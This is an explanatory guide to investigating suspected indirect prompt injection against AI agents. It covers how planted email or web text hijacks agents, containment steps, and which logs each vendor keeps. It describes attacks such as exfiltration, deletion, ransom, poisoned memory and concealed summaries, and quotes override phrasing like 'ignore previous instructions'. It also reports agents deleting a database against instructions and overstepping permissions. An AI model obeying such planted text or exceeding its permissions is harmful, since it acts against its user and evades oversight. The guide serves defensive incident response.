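# Responding to a suspected prompt injection: checking what an AI agent did and reporting the malicious content

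## How text in an email or web page can take over an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model will process, such as an email, and words it so that the model acts on it as an instruction. With a plain chatbot, the damage is mostly limited to a bad answer. An AI agent can also send mail, edit files and make payments, so the attacker's instruction can lead to actions in the user's name, often without the user seeing them. Someone then has to work out whether the agent followed the text, what it did, who put the text there and whom to tell.

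### Tool calls and context

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a function that searches a mailbox or fetches a web page. A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool, together with its arguments and the result the tool returned. For an outgoing email, the arguments are the recipient, subject and body.

The model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the process as a loop. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The application runs the tool (Anthropic's servers run some, such as web search) and sends back the original messages, the model's request and the new result. The model then either requests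 another tool or writes its final answer. This loop can repeat dozens of times in a single task.

A model's context is all the text it has when it chooses its next step. The application resends the conversation on each round, so an email the agent opened early in a task is normally still in the context many steps later. An instruction in that email can therefore take effect long after the agent opened it.

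### Why content can pass for an order

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of software that scores job applicants' CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. If the model complies, it has treated text it was supposed to assess as an instruction.

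Developers use special markers to give each stretch of text a role, such as user or tool, and they intend the model to use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep to these roles internally. They put identical passages of web text inside different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since only the markers varied, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. Yet when the researchers ran them on a conversation about gardening, the scores depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the markers. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation carried the user marker.

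This seems to carry over to attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. That is a correlation, but a rewriting test by Ye and colleagues gives stronger evidence of causation. When they rephrased forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The test supports the everyday case only indirectly, because it used fake reasoning, whereas an ordinary planted command imitates a user.

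Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) found no dedicated mechanism for distinguishing them in any of the nine models it covered. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) proposed building one in by rotating the numerical representation of data so that it differs from that of instructions, and their models did better on injection benchmarks. Developers also train their models to resist injection, but OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

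Specialists disagree about how new this problem is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats it as the latest form of an old problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from outside data. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that it has no analog in conventional security. David C takes a middle position. He accepts the similarity to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, but notes that developers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never interprets input as a command, and that language models have no equivalent safeguard.

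The comparison with a database is probably the most useful one to an investigator. A database runs a planted command at an identifiable moment, but a model has no such moment because it predicts each word from both the planted sentence and the user's request. The investigator therefore has to reason from what the agent did.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions by telling it to ignore previous instructions and asking what was written at the start of the document.

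An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone plants in content an agent will read, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. NIST calls this agent hijacking. The attacker needs no account on the system, only a way to send an email or publish a page, and the victim is the user who sets the agent to work. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as possible carriers.

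People often can't see the planted text. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, describes commands in web pages invisible to the human eye. But planted instructions can also be visible. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. One successful entry was a chatty note from "Nate", asking a friend to send a confirmation right away and promising pizza and beer in return. Someone skimming the inbox would take it for ordinary mail.

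Criminals seemed slow to adopt the method. In 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* that it had not yet seen significant adoption by attackers. By August 2026, Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for it.

### Present, read, acted on

A suspected injection raises three questions: whether malicious text was present, whether the agent read it, and whether the agent acted on it. People easily confuse these, but a yes to one doesn't answer the next.

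An agent can have access to suspect text without reading it, because it reads only what enters its context. In the two levels of the LLMail-Inject contest that used a search, the assistant received only the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so an attacker's email could be in the mailbox and never reach the model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises test set-ups that show what happens after retrieval but not whether a natural query would ever retrieve the text. The exposure point is the first step at which the suspect text enters the agent's context. An investigator can't identify it from the inbox alone, which shows only that the email arrived.

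An agent can also read an injected instruction, ignore it and carry on with its work. But the same agent may behave differently when it repeats the same task. When NIST's AI centre, CAISI, repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so a text that failed once could still work later.

The agent's answer also doesn't settle whether it followed an injected instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In the successful attack, the agent does both, and the user gets a summary that looks normal. This is concealment, meaning that the attack leaves no sign in the agent's answer to the user.

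Agents also perform unauthorised operations without any attacker. An unauthorised operation is an action that neither the user's request nor the agent's standing permissions covered. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an assistant in Australia, trying to book gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list. In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* notes that nobody had attacked it. The third question is therefore partly about cause, because an agent that misbehaved after reading a hostile email may have done so for some other reason.

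Two kinds of record can help answer these questions. A trace is the agent's own step-by-step record of a session, including its messages, tool calls and results. It can show that the text entered the agent's context. An audit log is a record of events kept by the service the agent acted on. For example, a mail server's list of sent messages can confirm that a message was sent.

### The harm that can follow

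The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For data theft, the researcher Simon Willison's rule of thumb is the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three is open to exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to answer the night's email, and a malicious message gets it to look up bank statements and share them with the attacker.

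Other attacks change or destroy things. In a demonstration against its own browser agent, OpenAI planted an email in a user's inbox; the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. One of NIST's test attacks had the agent email the five largest files in a cloud drive to a stranger, delete the originals along with the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. (The deleted sent message is also a piece of missing evidence.)

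Attackers also target money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Injected text can also target coding agents, which can alter or install software. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, researchers at Forever Security found a file on a customer's machine that looked like engineering notes. It contained instructions for agents to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

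Distorted advice is harder to spot because the agent's tool calls may all be legitimate. For example, a listing for a flat might contain an instruction to recommend that flat regardless of the user's criteria. An agent that follows the instruction may only read pages and write an answer, so the harm is in the recommendation itself.

Many agents keep a memory of notes that load in later sessions, and an injected instruction can end up in those notes. Deleting the original email does not remove a note that the agent has already saved. A sponsored article in SC Media compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads every session. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks that research teams had demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

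### Why it does not look like a break-in

An ordinary intruder has to break in, which tends to leave traces such as a stolen password used from a strange place, a run of failed logins, or a program that doesn't belong on the machine. A hijacked agent already has the user's privileges and acts through tools its owner gave it, so the service it connects to records a valid credential and a permitted operation.

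Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has authority that the attacker lacks, and the attacker gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber agencies, includes a confused-deputy scenario. TechInformed reports the agencies' warning that an agent with excessive permissions can amplify a single compromise.

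Attackers can also choose actions close to the agent's task. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately designed their scenarios this way. In one, a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor while editing the code. Many such steps would pass inspection if reviewed alone. An accounts assistant emails outside addresses all day, so one of those emails looks suspicious only when compared with what the user asked for and what the agent had just read. However, David C expects attackers to need several tries, and recommends watching for the failed tool calls that those tries produce.

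### The invoice case

In an invented example, an accounts assistant can read mail, search and read files, fetch web pages, send mail and write to its memory. It has all of Willison's trifecta, and its memory could carry instructions into later sessions. At 09:00 its user asks it to summarise the week's supplier invoices. It makes 48 tool calls, and at call 17 it opens an email from a known supplier that contains hidden instructions. Its answer to the user looks normal. At 14:30 a colleague notices the hidden text. Twelve colleagues' assistants also read the email.

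In this invented example, two of the questions already have answers. The hidden text was present, and the assistant read it at call 17, which is the exposure point. The email can't explain the 16 calls before that, but the hidden text may have influenced any or none of the 31 calls after it. The normal-looking summary is weak evidence that the assistant ignored the hidden text, since a well-concealed attack would have produced one too. The discovery came five and a half hours after the request, which was long enough for a later session to load a poisoned note. The supplier's name on the email doesn't show who wrote the hidden text.

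With twelve colleagues involved, there is more to check. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a single poisoned document can affect every user whose query retrieves it, and an email can likewise affect every assistant it reaches. But each assistant ran its own session, perhaps for a different request. One may have sent a file out while the other eleven ignored the text, so a clean result for the first assistant wouldn't clear the others.

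## The first hour: stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

In the first hour, responders have to stop the agent from doing more harm and preserve the record of what it has already done, and these two jobs can interfere with each other. What raised the alarm also matters, because some signs point to text that may have had no effect, and others to an agent that has already acted.

A user who finds hidden text in an email has good evidence that the text was present, but no evidence that an agent read it. A mail filter's alert is weaker evidence that hidden text was present, because filters make mistakes. If the filter stopped the message before delivery, the agent probably never saw it.

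The most urgent signs are those suggesting that the agent has already done something, such as a customer asking why the company's assistant sent them a contract, or a sharing link in another system that nobody remembers creating. Neither sign shows why the agent acted, and an outsider who reports a problem could be mistaken or lying. Even so, NIST's general guide to handling incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), advises organisations to set up a way to receive outsiders' reports and to take them seriously.

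### Warnings from the agent itself

Google's Gemini checks emails and documents before it summarises them. If some are suspicious, it leaves them out. Google says it then displays "Some content was excluded for security reasons". If all of them are suspicious, or the conversation contains an injection attempt, the notice is "A security risk was identified and blocked". An example from Google (2025) shows a yellow banner in Docs, with Gemini's response removed. Such a notice is fairly good evidence that suspicious content was present and Gemini kept it out of that answer. But the standard wording doesn't identify the suspicious item, so the user still has to find it.

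Other agents warn the user before acting. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes two automatic checks in the company's browser agent, one on incoming content and one on each action before it runs. The software blocks a flagged action or pauses it for the user's approval. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before consequential steps such as sending an email, and Microsoft says its Copilot defences include human approval for actions that could alter content or send it out. A request for approval shows what the agent was about to do, but agents ask about legitimate actions too. The request may also be vague. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a researcher's 2025 test of an earlier OpenAI agent, found that most confirmation messages were generic and left it unclear which text was suspect. The user should refuse the action and take a screenshot of the request.

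Some defences can act without alerting the user. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a scanner adds its warning to the model's context, so responders can look for it in the trace. Microsoft says Copilot ignores injected instructions once it detects them in retrieved data.

The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that no attack occurred. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in its own tests, but still tells users that the risk is not zero. It advises them to stop the task if Claude starts discussing unrelated topics, opening unexpected websites or asking for sensitive information.

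A warning can also be part of the attack. Permiso, a security firm, showed that injected text could make Copilot end an email summary with a fake sign-in alert and a link. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes the same trick against Gemini, where the fake alert warned of a stolen password and gave a phone number to call. A warning inside the answer's text is just model output, so the user shouldn't follow its links or call its numbers. If the alert came from hidden text in an email, it is strong evidence that the agent followed that text.

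### Five steps, in order

1. Block outgoing actions, and leave the session open. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email, so this comes before any copying, and switching off a tool normally leaves the conversation intact. Web browsing has to go off too, because an agent can leak data through the address of a page it fetches, a risk for which OpenAI built a separate safeguard. Payments, deletions and memory writing should go off at the same time.

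2. Pause scheduled runs. A chat that has stopped may have left work running, and Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* advises users to check for remaining processes and scheduled tasks separately. A later run could read the same email again, act on a poisoned memory note or overwrite records. It is better to pause the schedule than to delete it, since the injected text may have created it.

3. Save the context, the memory and the original content. By now the agent should be unable to do more damage, and the remaining steps could close the session or change what is in it.

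4. Revoke credentials. Switching off the agent's tools does nothing about an attacker who has a copy of its access token. Revocation comes after saving because it may end the session or cut off access to connected records. If there is any sign that a token has leaked, it moves to the front.

5. Find other agents that read the same content. This search goes faster with details from the saved original, such as the sender, the message's identifier or a phrase from the hidden text. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed on other targets. Every agent that turns up needs the same treatment, starting with the block on outgoing actions.

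Two people can do some of this in parallel. The first step is much easier if the organisation has prepared for it. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) recommends being able to cut an agent off from a single connector (the link to a service such as mail) within minutes and without redeploying the whole application. Otherwise the only option may be to shut down a system that many people are using.

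The saved context should include the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool calls and their results, the model version and settings, and the model's exact output. Running the task again may not reproduce any of it. Responders should also save a separate copy of the agent's memory, because a poisoned note there may be the best evidence of what happened.

For an email, the evidence to keep is the original raw message with its headers and attachments. A screenshot won't capture hidden text, and forwarding can change the message. A web page needs saving at once because its owner can edit it. Quarantined email also needs saving before it is deleted. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced that the company's mail filter would automatically quarantine messages identified with high confidence as containing an injection, and according to O365Reports, quarantined mail is permanently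 deleted after 15 days by default.

Whoever makes the copies should write down what they copied, when and from where, along with every change they made to the agent. Nelson and colleagues say that many incidents don't need formal chain-of-custody procedures, but they treat the collected data as evidence whose integrity and origin need protecting. The copies will contain private mail, so few people should have access to them.

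### When stopping the agent destroys the record

Switching off a tool stops an agent and preserves the record of what it did. Closing the session or resetting the memory may also stop it, but can destroy the only record. Guidance that calls all three "containment" can mislead someone in a hurry.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (dated 27 October 2025) calls for "Forensic copies before containment" and for containment that doesn't destroy evidence. But its containment measures for models with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, and these appear above the instruction to make copies. Someone following the steps in order could erase the evidence before reaching the advice to save it.

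Copying everything first is also too strict if the agent is still sending mail. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and investigating thoroughly. They warn that deliberately waiting to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. Letting an intruder continue in a monitored environment, the case they have in mind, is riskier than spending ten minutes on an export, but an active agent can do a lot in ten minutes. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and choose reversible measures. In most cases, responders can limit the harm and keep the evidence by blocking the agent's tools before copying and leaving any reset until afterwards.

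Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence if its tools can't be switched off separately and its conversation disappears when closed. Losing the evidence is justified if the agent is doing serious harm now, such as sending out private files, making payments or deleting data that has no backup, and there is no other way to stop it in time. Even then, taking a phone photo of the screen takes only seconds. If the agent runs on a local computer, disconnecting the network may stop it from sending data while keeping the session open, though it could still delete local files.

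If the agent is idle, there is no good reason to wipe anything before copying it. Losing evidence can hurt people, because without it nobody may be able to tell whose data left the organisation.

### What the published playbooks leave out

The Coalition for Secure AI also provides sample playbooks, but the one for prompt injection is thin. It starts with a scan for known attack patterns and ends there if the scan finds nothing, so an attack with new wording could go undetected. If the scan finds an injection in web content, the steps are to re-score, filter or remove the retrieved document, alert the security team and log the incident. They don't include copying the original, revoking credentials, reviewing the agent's tool calls or looking for other sessions that read the same page. The alert includes a trace, but full logging is the last step.

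This is only a sample, and other parts of the framework cover some of the gaps. Two other playbooks in the same collection do better. In the poisoned memory playbook, responders isolate the session and send analysts a snapshot of the memory before anyone prunes it. In the stolen cloud credentials playbook, they disable the keys and check the access logs for exfiltration. An injection response needs all of these steps, since a hijacked agent may have both a memory and working credentials.

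The coalition maps its advice to NIST SP 800-61r3, a guide by Nelson and colleagues that organises incident response under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Under Respond, the coalition lists switching to safe snapshots, throttling access and revoking leaked keys. Under Recover, it lists restoring earlier agent states and removing unsafe memory.

The mapping can help check that a plan is complete, but it doesn't give the order of steps for the first hour. Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out detailed procedures because these vary too much between organisations and change too often for a fixed document. Each organisation therefore has to write its own sequence, preferably before an incident.

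### How serious to assume it is

In the first hour, nobody knows what the agent did, but someone can usually find out what it was able to do. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend judging severity by potential access as well as by confirmed actions. They cite a method from OWASP, a software security group, that scores several kinds of impact and takes the highest score as the overall severity. The same rule works for an agent's permissions:

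| Severity | Could read | Could change | Could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public pages | Nothing beyond its answer | Only its answer to the user |
| Medium | Routine internal files | Drafts or its own memory | Messages to colleagues |
| High | Private mail, personal data, contracts | Shared files or business records | Email or web requests to outsiders |
| Critical | Passwords or access tokens | Payments, permissions or files without backups | Bulk data to outsiders without approval |

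The highest cell sets the level. This will overrate some incidents, such as one where the agent could read a password but had no way to pass it on. That seems acceptable because responders can lower the level once they have checked the records. Incidents at any level need a faster response if the agent is still running.

### Mistakes that make things worse

The most natural mistake is to delete the email. Deleting it may remove the hidden text and the headers needed to trace the message, while copies stay in other mailboxes. Official advice can encourage this mistake. The Isle of Man centre, for example, tells responders to block or strip the malicious source without first telling them to copy it. Saving the original and then moving the message to a quarantine folder that no agent can read gives the same protection as deleting it.

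Another mistake is to ask the affected session what happened. The hidden text is probably still in its context and could influence the reply, and an agent's account of its own actions is unreliable evidence in any case. The question may also set off more tool calls, and it adds new material to the record the investigator is trying to preserve.

Giving the suspicious email to a second agent that has tools can cause a second incident. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI analysis tools can become targets too, and suggests running them in isolated environments. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a model's safety training or filters may make it refuse to analyse hostile text. For a first look, a plain text editor with no connection to any agent is enough. Forwarding the email to colleagues for their opinion is also risky if their AI assistants read their mail.

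### The invoice case from 14:30

In the hypothetical invoice case, the assistant's mail and file credentials are still valid when someone finds the hidden text at 14:30. The incident starts at high severity because the assistant could read private mail and send messages to outsiders. It becomes critical if the file search could reach stored passwords.

The administrator first switches off outgoing mail, web fetching and memory writing, and does the same for the twelve colleagues' assistants without waiting for the fifth step. The administrator then pauses scheduled runs for all thirteen assistants and asks everyone not to move, delete or forward the email.

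The next step is to copy the first assistant's session, with all 48 tool calls and their results, along with its memory and the raw email. If the export is slow, calls 17 to 48 come first, because they cover everything from the exposure point onwards. The other twelve sessions and their memories need separate copies.

The mail and file credentials stay valid for these few minutes, which is a reasonable risk while the tools are off and nothing seems to be happening. If the mail server shows another message leaving the account, either the block has failed or someone else is using the credentials, and the administrator should revoke them immediately, even if the copying is unfinished. Otherwise, the administrator should revoke the credentials for all thirteen assistants as soon as the copies are safe, but should not reset any memory until someone has opened the copies and confirmed that they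 are complete.

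## What records an agent leaves and what they omit

Besides the agent's trace and the audit logs of the services it acted on, an investigator may be able to use a log kept by the agent's maker and the customer's network logs. Different people hold these records, and some expire within weeks.

| Record | What it can prove | Who holds it | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | Which text entered the context, which tools the agent called and what came back | The application's developer, the agent's maker, or the user's own computer | Export the session or copy the local file |
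| Agent service's audit log | Who used the agent, when, and sometimes which files it opened | The maker, on the customer's behalf | Ask an administrator with access to the compliance portal |
| Logs of the mail, file, database or code service | That a message left, a file changed or new code arrived, and under which account | Whoever runs that service | Ask its administrator, or ask an outside provider to preserve them |
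| Network logs | That a device contacted a site, when, and how much data it sent | The customer's network or security team | Ask for the firewall, proxy and domain-lookup logs for the session |

The trace is the best evidence of what the agent read, but it is weaker evidence of what happened in other systems, because a result such as "message sent" is only the tool's report. The mail server's log can confirm that the message left, but it may not show whether the user or the agent sent it, since both often use the same credentials. Database logs may not even show which session a query came from, because an application may run every session's queries under one shared account.

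Network logs usually have the least detail. Most websites encrypt their traffic, so unless the company decrypts it at a proxy, the logs show the site's name but not the page or the data.

### The fields an investigation needs

A complete record of a tool call lets someone reconstruct what the model had in its context and what it did next. For call 17 in the invented invoice case, where the assistant opens the supplier's email, it might look like this:

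| Field | Call 17 (invented) | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 October 2026, 09:02:41, UTC+1 | Places the call among events in other logs |
| Identity | The accounts user, through the assistant's mail credential | Helps tell the user, the agent and a thief with a stolen token apart |
| Session identifier | Session A-302, call 17 | Links the call to the rest of the session |
| Model version | The exact version and its settings | Another version might have behaved differently |
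| Full prompt | The developer's instructions, the user's request, and calls 1 to 16 with their results | Shows everything that could have influenced the call |
| Tool name | read_mail | Shows what kind of action it was |
| Arguments | The identifier of the supplier's email | Shows which email the agent asked for |
| Result | Success, one message | Shows whether the call worked |
| Retrieved content | The email's complete text, including the hidden instructions | Proves that the text entered the context |
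| Approval | None needed, since reading mail is a standing permission | Shows whether a person agreed to the action |

Real records often lack detail. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, part of the documentation for its compliance tools, includes a sample in which an agent reads a test file. One entry records the tool call, with the tool's name, the file path and an identifier. A separate entry, stamped 27 seconds later, records the result, with the same identifier, the file's text and an error flag. Neither entry has a field for approval, and a placeholder replaces the developer's instructions.

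At the end of the sample, the agent tells the user that it has updated the test, but the only tool call shown is the one that read the file. Anthropic probably shortened the example. In a real transcript, this mismatch would mean that the agent's statement was false or that a call was missing from the transcript.

### OpenTelemetry and message content

Developers who build their own agents can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. Its conventions for generative AI give fields such as the model's name and the tool's name the same labels in every application.

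These conventions are not final. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists their status as "Development". The AI fields have since moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, and Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* dates that repository to 5 May 2026. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes the conventions there as still in development.

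By default, an application that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not record instructions, user messages or model outputs, because they are sensitive and often large. Developers must opt in to record them, or to record the arguments and results of tool calls. In one of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a model calls a tool to get the weather in Paris. The span for the tool call contains the tool's name, its type and the call's identifier, but not the city. If the tool had sent email instead, the same fields would show that the agent called it, but not the recipient or the contents of the message.

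There is a good reason to leave prompt content out of logs by default, since a log full of private prompts is a target for theft. But without that content, an investigator can't tell whether the hidden text reached the model. Turning on content capture after an incident helps only with later sessions.

The investigator should ask the developer which content-recording setting was active at the time. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the documentation for a Python library, lists four modes: no content, content in spans, content in events, or both. Developers can also store the content separately and put only a reference in the span, so content that seems to be missing from a trace may be available elsewhere. Even with all recording turned on, the standard fields for a tool call don't include the user's approval, so the investigator has to look for it in the application's own records.

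### What the main products keep

If an organisation has auditing switched on, its Copilot interactions are automatically logged in Microsoft's compliance portal, Purview. A record can include the user, the application, the model version and the files or emails that Copilot accessed. Each file or email can carry a flag showing whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it, so responders can quickly search for other affected sessions. The detector can miss an injection, so an item whose flag is unset may still contain one.

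The Copilot audit log identifies each prompt and response but doesn't contain their text. Soto explains in *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* that Microsoft left the text out deliberately, partly because an attacker with a stolen administrator account could otherwise read everyone's prompts. An investigator can get the text through Purview eDiscovery, a search tool for legal cases, which requires its own permissions.

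OpenAI's enterprise logs contain more of the session. Elastic, whose software collects these logs, says they include conversation messages, requests to connected apps, and the tool calls, prompts and responses of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also include memory access by workspace agents, which could help investigators check whether an injected instruction ended up in a saved note.

Anthropic offers business customers a Compliance API, which administrators use to retrieve records. Its activity feed is a conventional audit log. The example in Anthropic's *Compliance API* records that a user created a chat, with the user's email address, IP address and browser, but nothing from the chat itself. For Enterprise customers, the API also returns transcripts from Claude Code, Claude in Chrome and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The transcripts include prompts, answers, tool calls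 and the text of tool results.

Cowork was once missing from Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports, according to MintMCP, a vendor in this field. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* has since announced transcripts for both products, but some sessions are still not covered, including Claude Code sessions in the cloud and those run through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines only while the organisation has the Compliance API switched on, and it warns that the gaps can't be filled later.

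Even a transcript that looks complete may lack the injected text. Anthropic replaces images, PDFs and web search results with placeholders, though it keeps the search query. To check a PDF, the investigator needs the original file. By default, Anthropic also cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result at 10,000 bytes, so an instruction at the end of a long email could be missing. The cuts are marked in the transcript, and an administrator can request a higher limit, up to about 1 MiB. The transcripts also omit the model's reasoning and the developer's instructions.

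Google Workspace administrators can look for Gemini activity in the admin console's audit logs and should check how far back those logs go before relying on them.

Coding agents also save transcripts on the user's computer. *How Sessions Work*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, describes a file to which the program adds each message, response and tool call. When the conversation gets too long for the model's context, the program writes a summary and continues from that. The model may then be working from a summary of a malicious file rather than its exact words, so the investigator needs both the summary and the original text. Codex keeps similar local files, which include its tool calls and their outputs.

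Retention varies widely:

| Record | Content | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Purview records for Copilot | Metadata only | Depends on the organisation's audit plan (180 days for non-Microsoft AI apps) |
| OpenAI compliance logs | Messages, tool calls and app requests | 30 days |
| Anthropic activity feed | Events without message text | Six years |
| Anthropic transcripts, sessions on users' machines | Prompts, answers, tool calls and text results | Six years by default, or the organisation's own limit; at most 30 days under its settings for US health-privacy law |
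| Anthropic transcripts, Cowork in the cloud | The same | No default period |
| Anthropic audit-log export | Events and identifiers | Reaches back 180 days |
| Claude Code files on the user's machine, according to *How Sessions Work* | Messages, responses and tool calls | 30 days |

The 30-day limits are the most likely to leave an investigator without records. If someone notices hidden text five weeks after the session, OpenAI's platform will no longer have the logs. OpenAI advises customers who need logs for longer to download them continuously. Claude Code deletes old transcripts the next time it starts, so the investigator should copy the files before anyone reopens it.

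A long retention period can still leave a partial record. For sessions on users' machines, Anthropic applies its retention limit to each model call separately, so the start of a long session expires first. That could remove the record of the agent's exposure to the injection while leaving the later tool calls. A "not found" error for a session can mean that it never existed, that it expired, that the organisation had opted out of data retention, or that the administrator's key doesn't cover it. Recent sessions can also take a few minutes to appear.

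### The Copilot audit log in 2025

A log can also omit actions while appearing to work. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training firm Pistachio was testing a feature the company was building around Microsoft's audit log when he noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the log.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* contains Korman's account of missing audit log entries. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log recorded that Copilot had accessed it on the user's behalf. When Korman asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log recorded no access. He says this worked on any file, including ones he had never opened through Copilot.

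Korman reported the problem to Microsoft immediately. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, a stage that comes before work on a fix in its own process, but Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July. On 2 August, Microsoft told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August and he could publish from 18 August.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. It first told Korman that customers didn't need a CVE because they had nothing to install. After he pointed to its published policy, it said the reason was that the flaw wasn't critical. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the problem. Microsoft's reasons come from Korman's account, but heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that the company had not informed the affected customers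 or the public.

Microsoft's fix to Copilot's audit records seems to have worked, at least in one test of one kind of request. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it. The audit record listed the files Copilot had used.

It is harder to say how many older records are wrong. Korman thinks the log is probably incomplete at any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025. He found the gap by chance, so it was easy to trigger, but he had no data from other organisations. He later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier, so the gap may also have affected records from 2024.

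An auditor reviewing that period can still use the file accesses in the log, but Copilot may also have accessed files that the log doesn't list. There is no sign that the fix restored the missing entries. Copilot's saved prompts and responses may fill some of the gap, for example if an answer contains details from an unlisted file.

Korman was concerned about dishonest employees, but an injected instruction might have exploited the same flaw. Exploiting it took only an ordinary request to leave out a link, and an attacker could have hidden that request in an email. The request then wouldn't appear in the user's prompt, so searching prompts for such wording would miss it.

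Records of changes to agents can also have gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that, from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of administrative action. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation logging and published the changes without creating those log entries. Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but two of the four actions were again missing from the logs when Datadog tested it in November. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

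Before relying on any log, an investigator can easily test it using Datadog's method, which is to perform a known action, wait 24 hours and search the log for that action. However, a successful test today doesn't prove that the log was working on the day of the incident.

### Actions on the maker's servers

A company's firewall can record only the traffic that crosses it. If an agent runs on an employee's laptop and opens a web page, the request goes through the company's network. If the agent runs on its maker's servers, the employee's browser connects to those servers, and they fetch the page. The company's logs then show only an ordinary visit to the maker's website.

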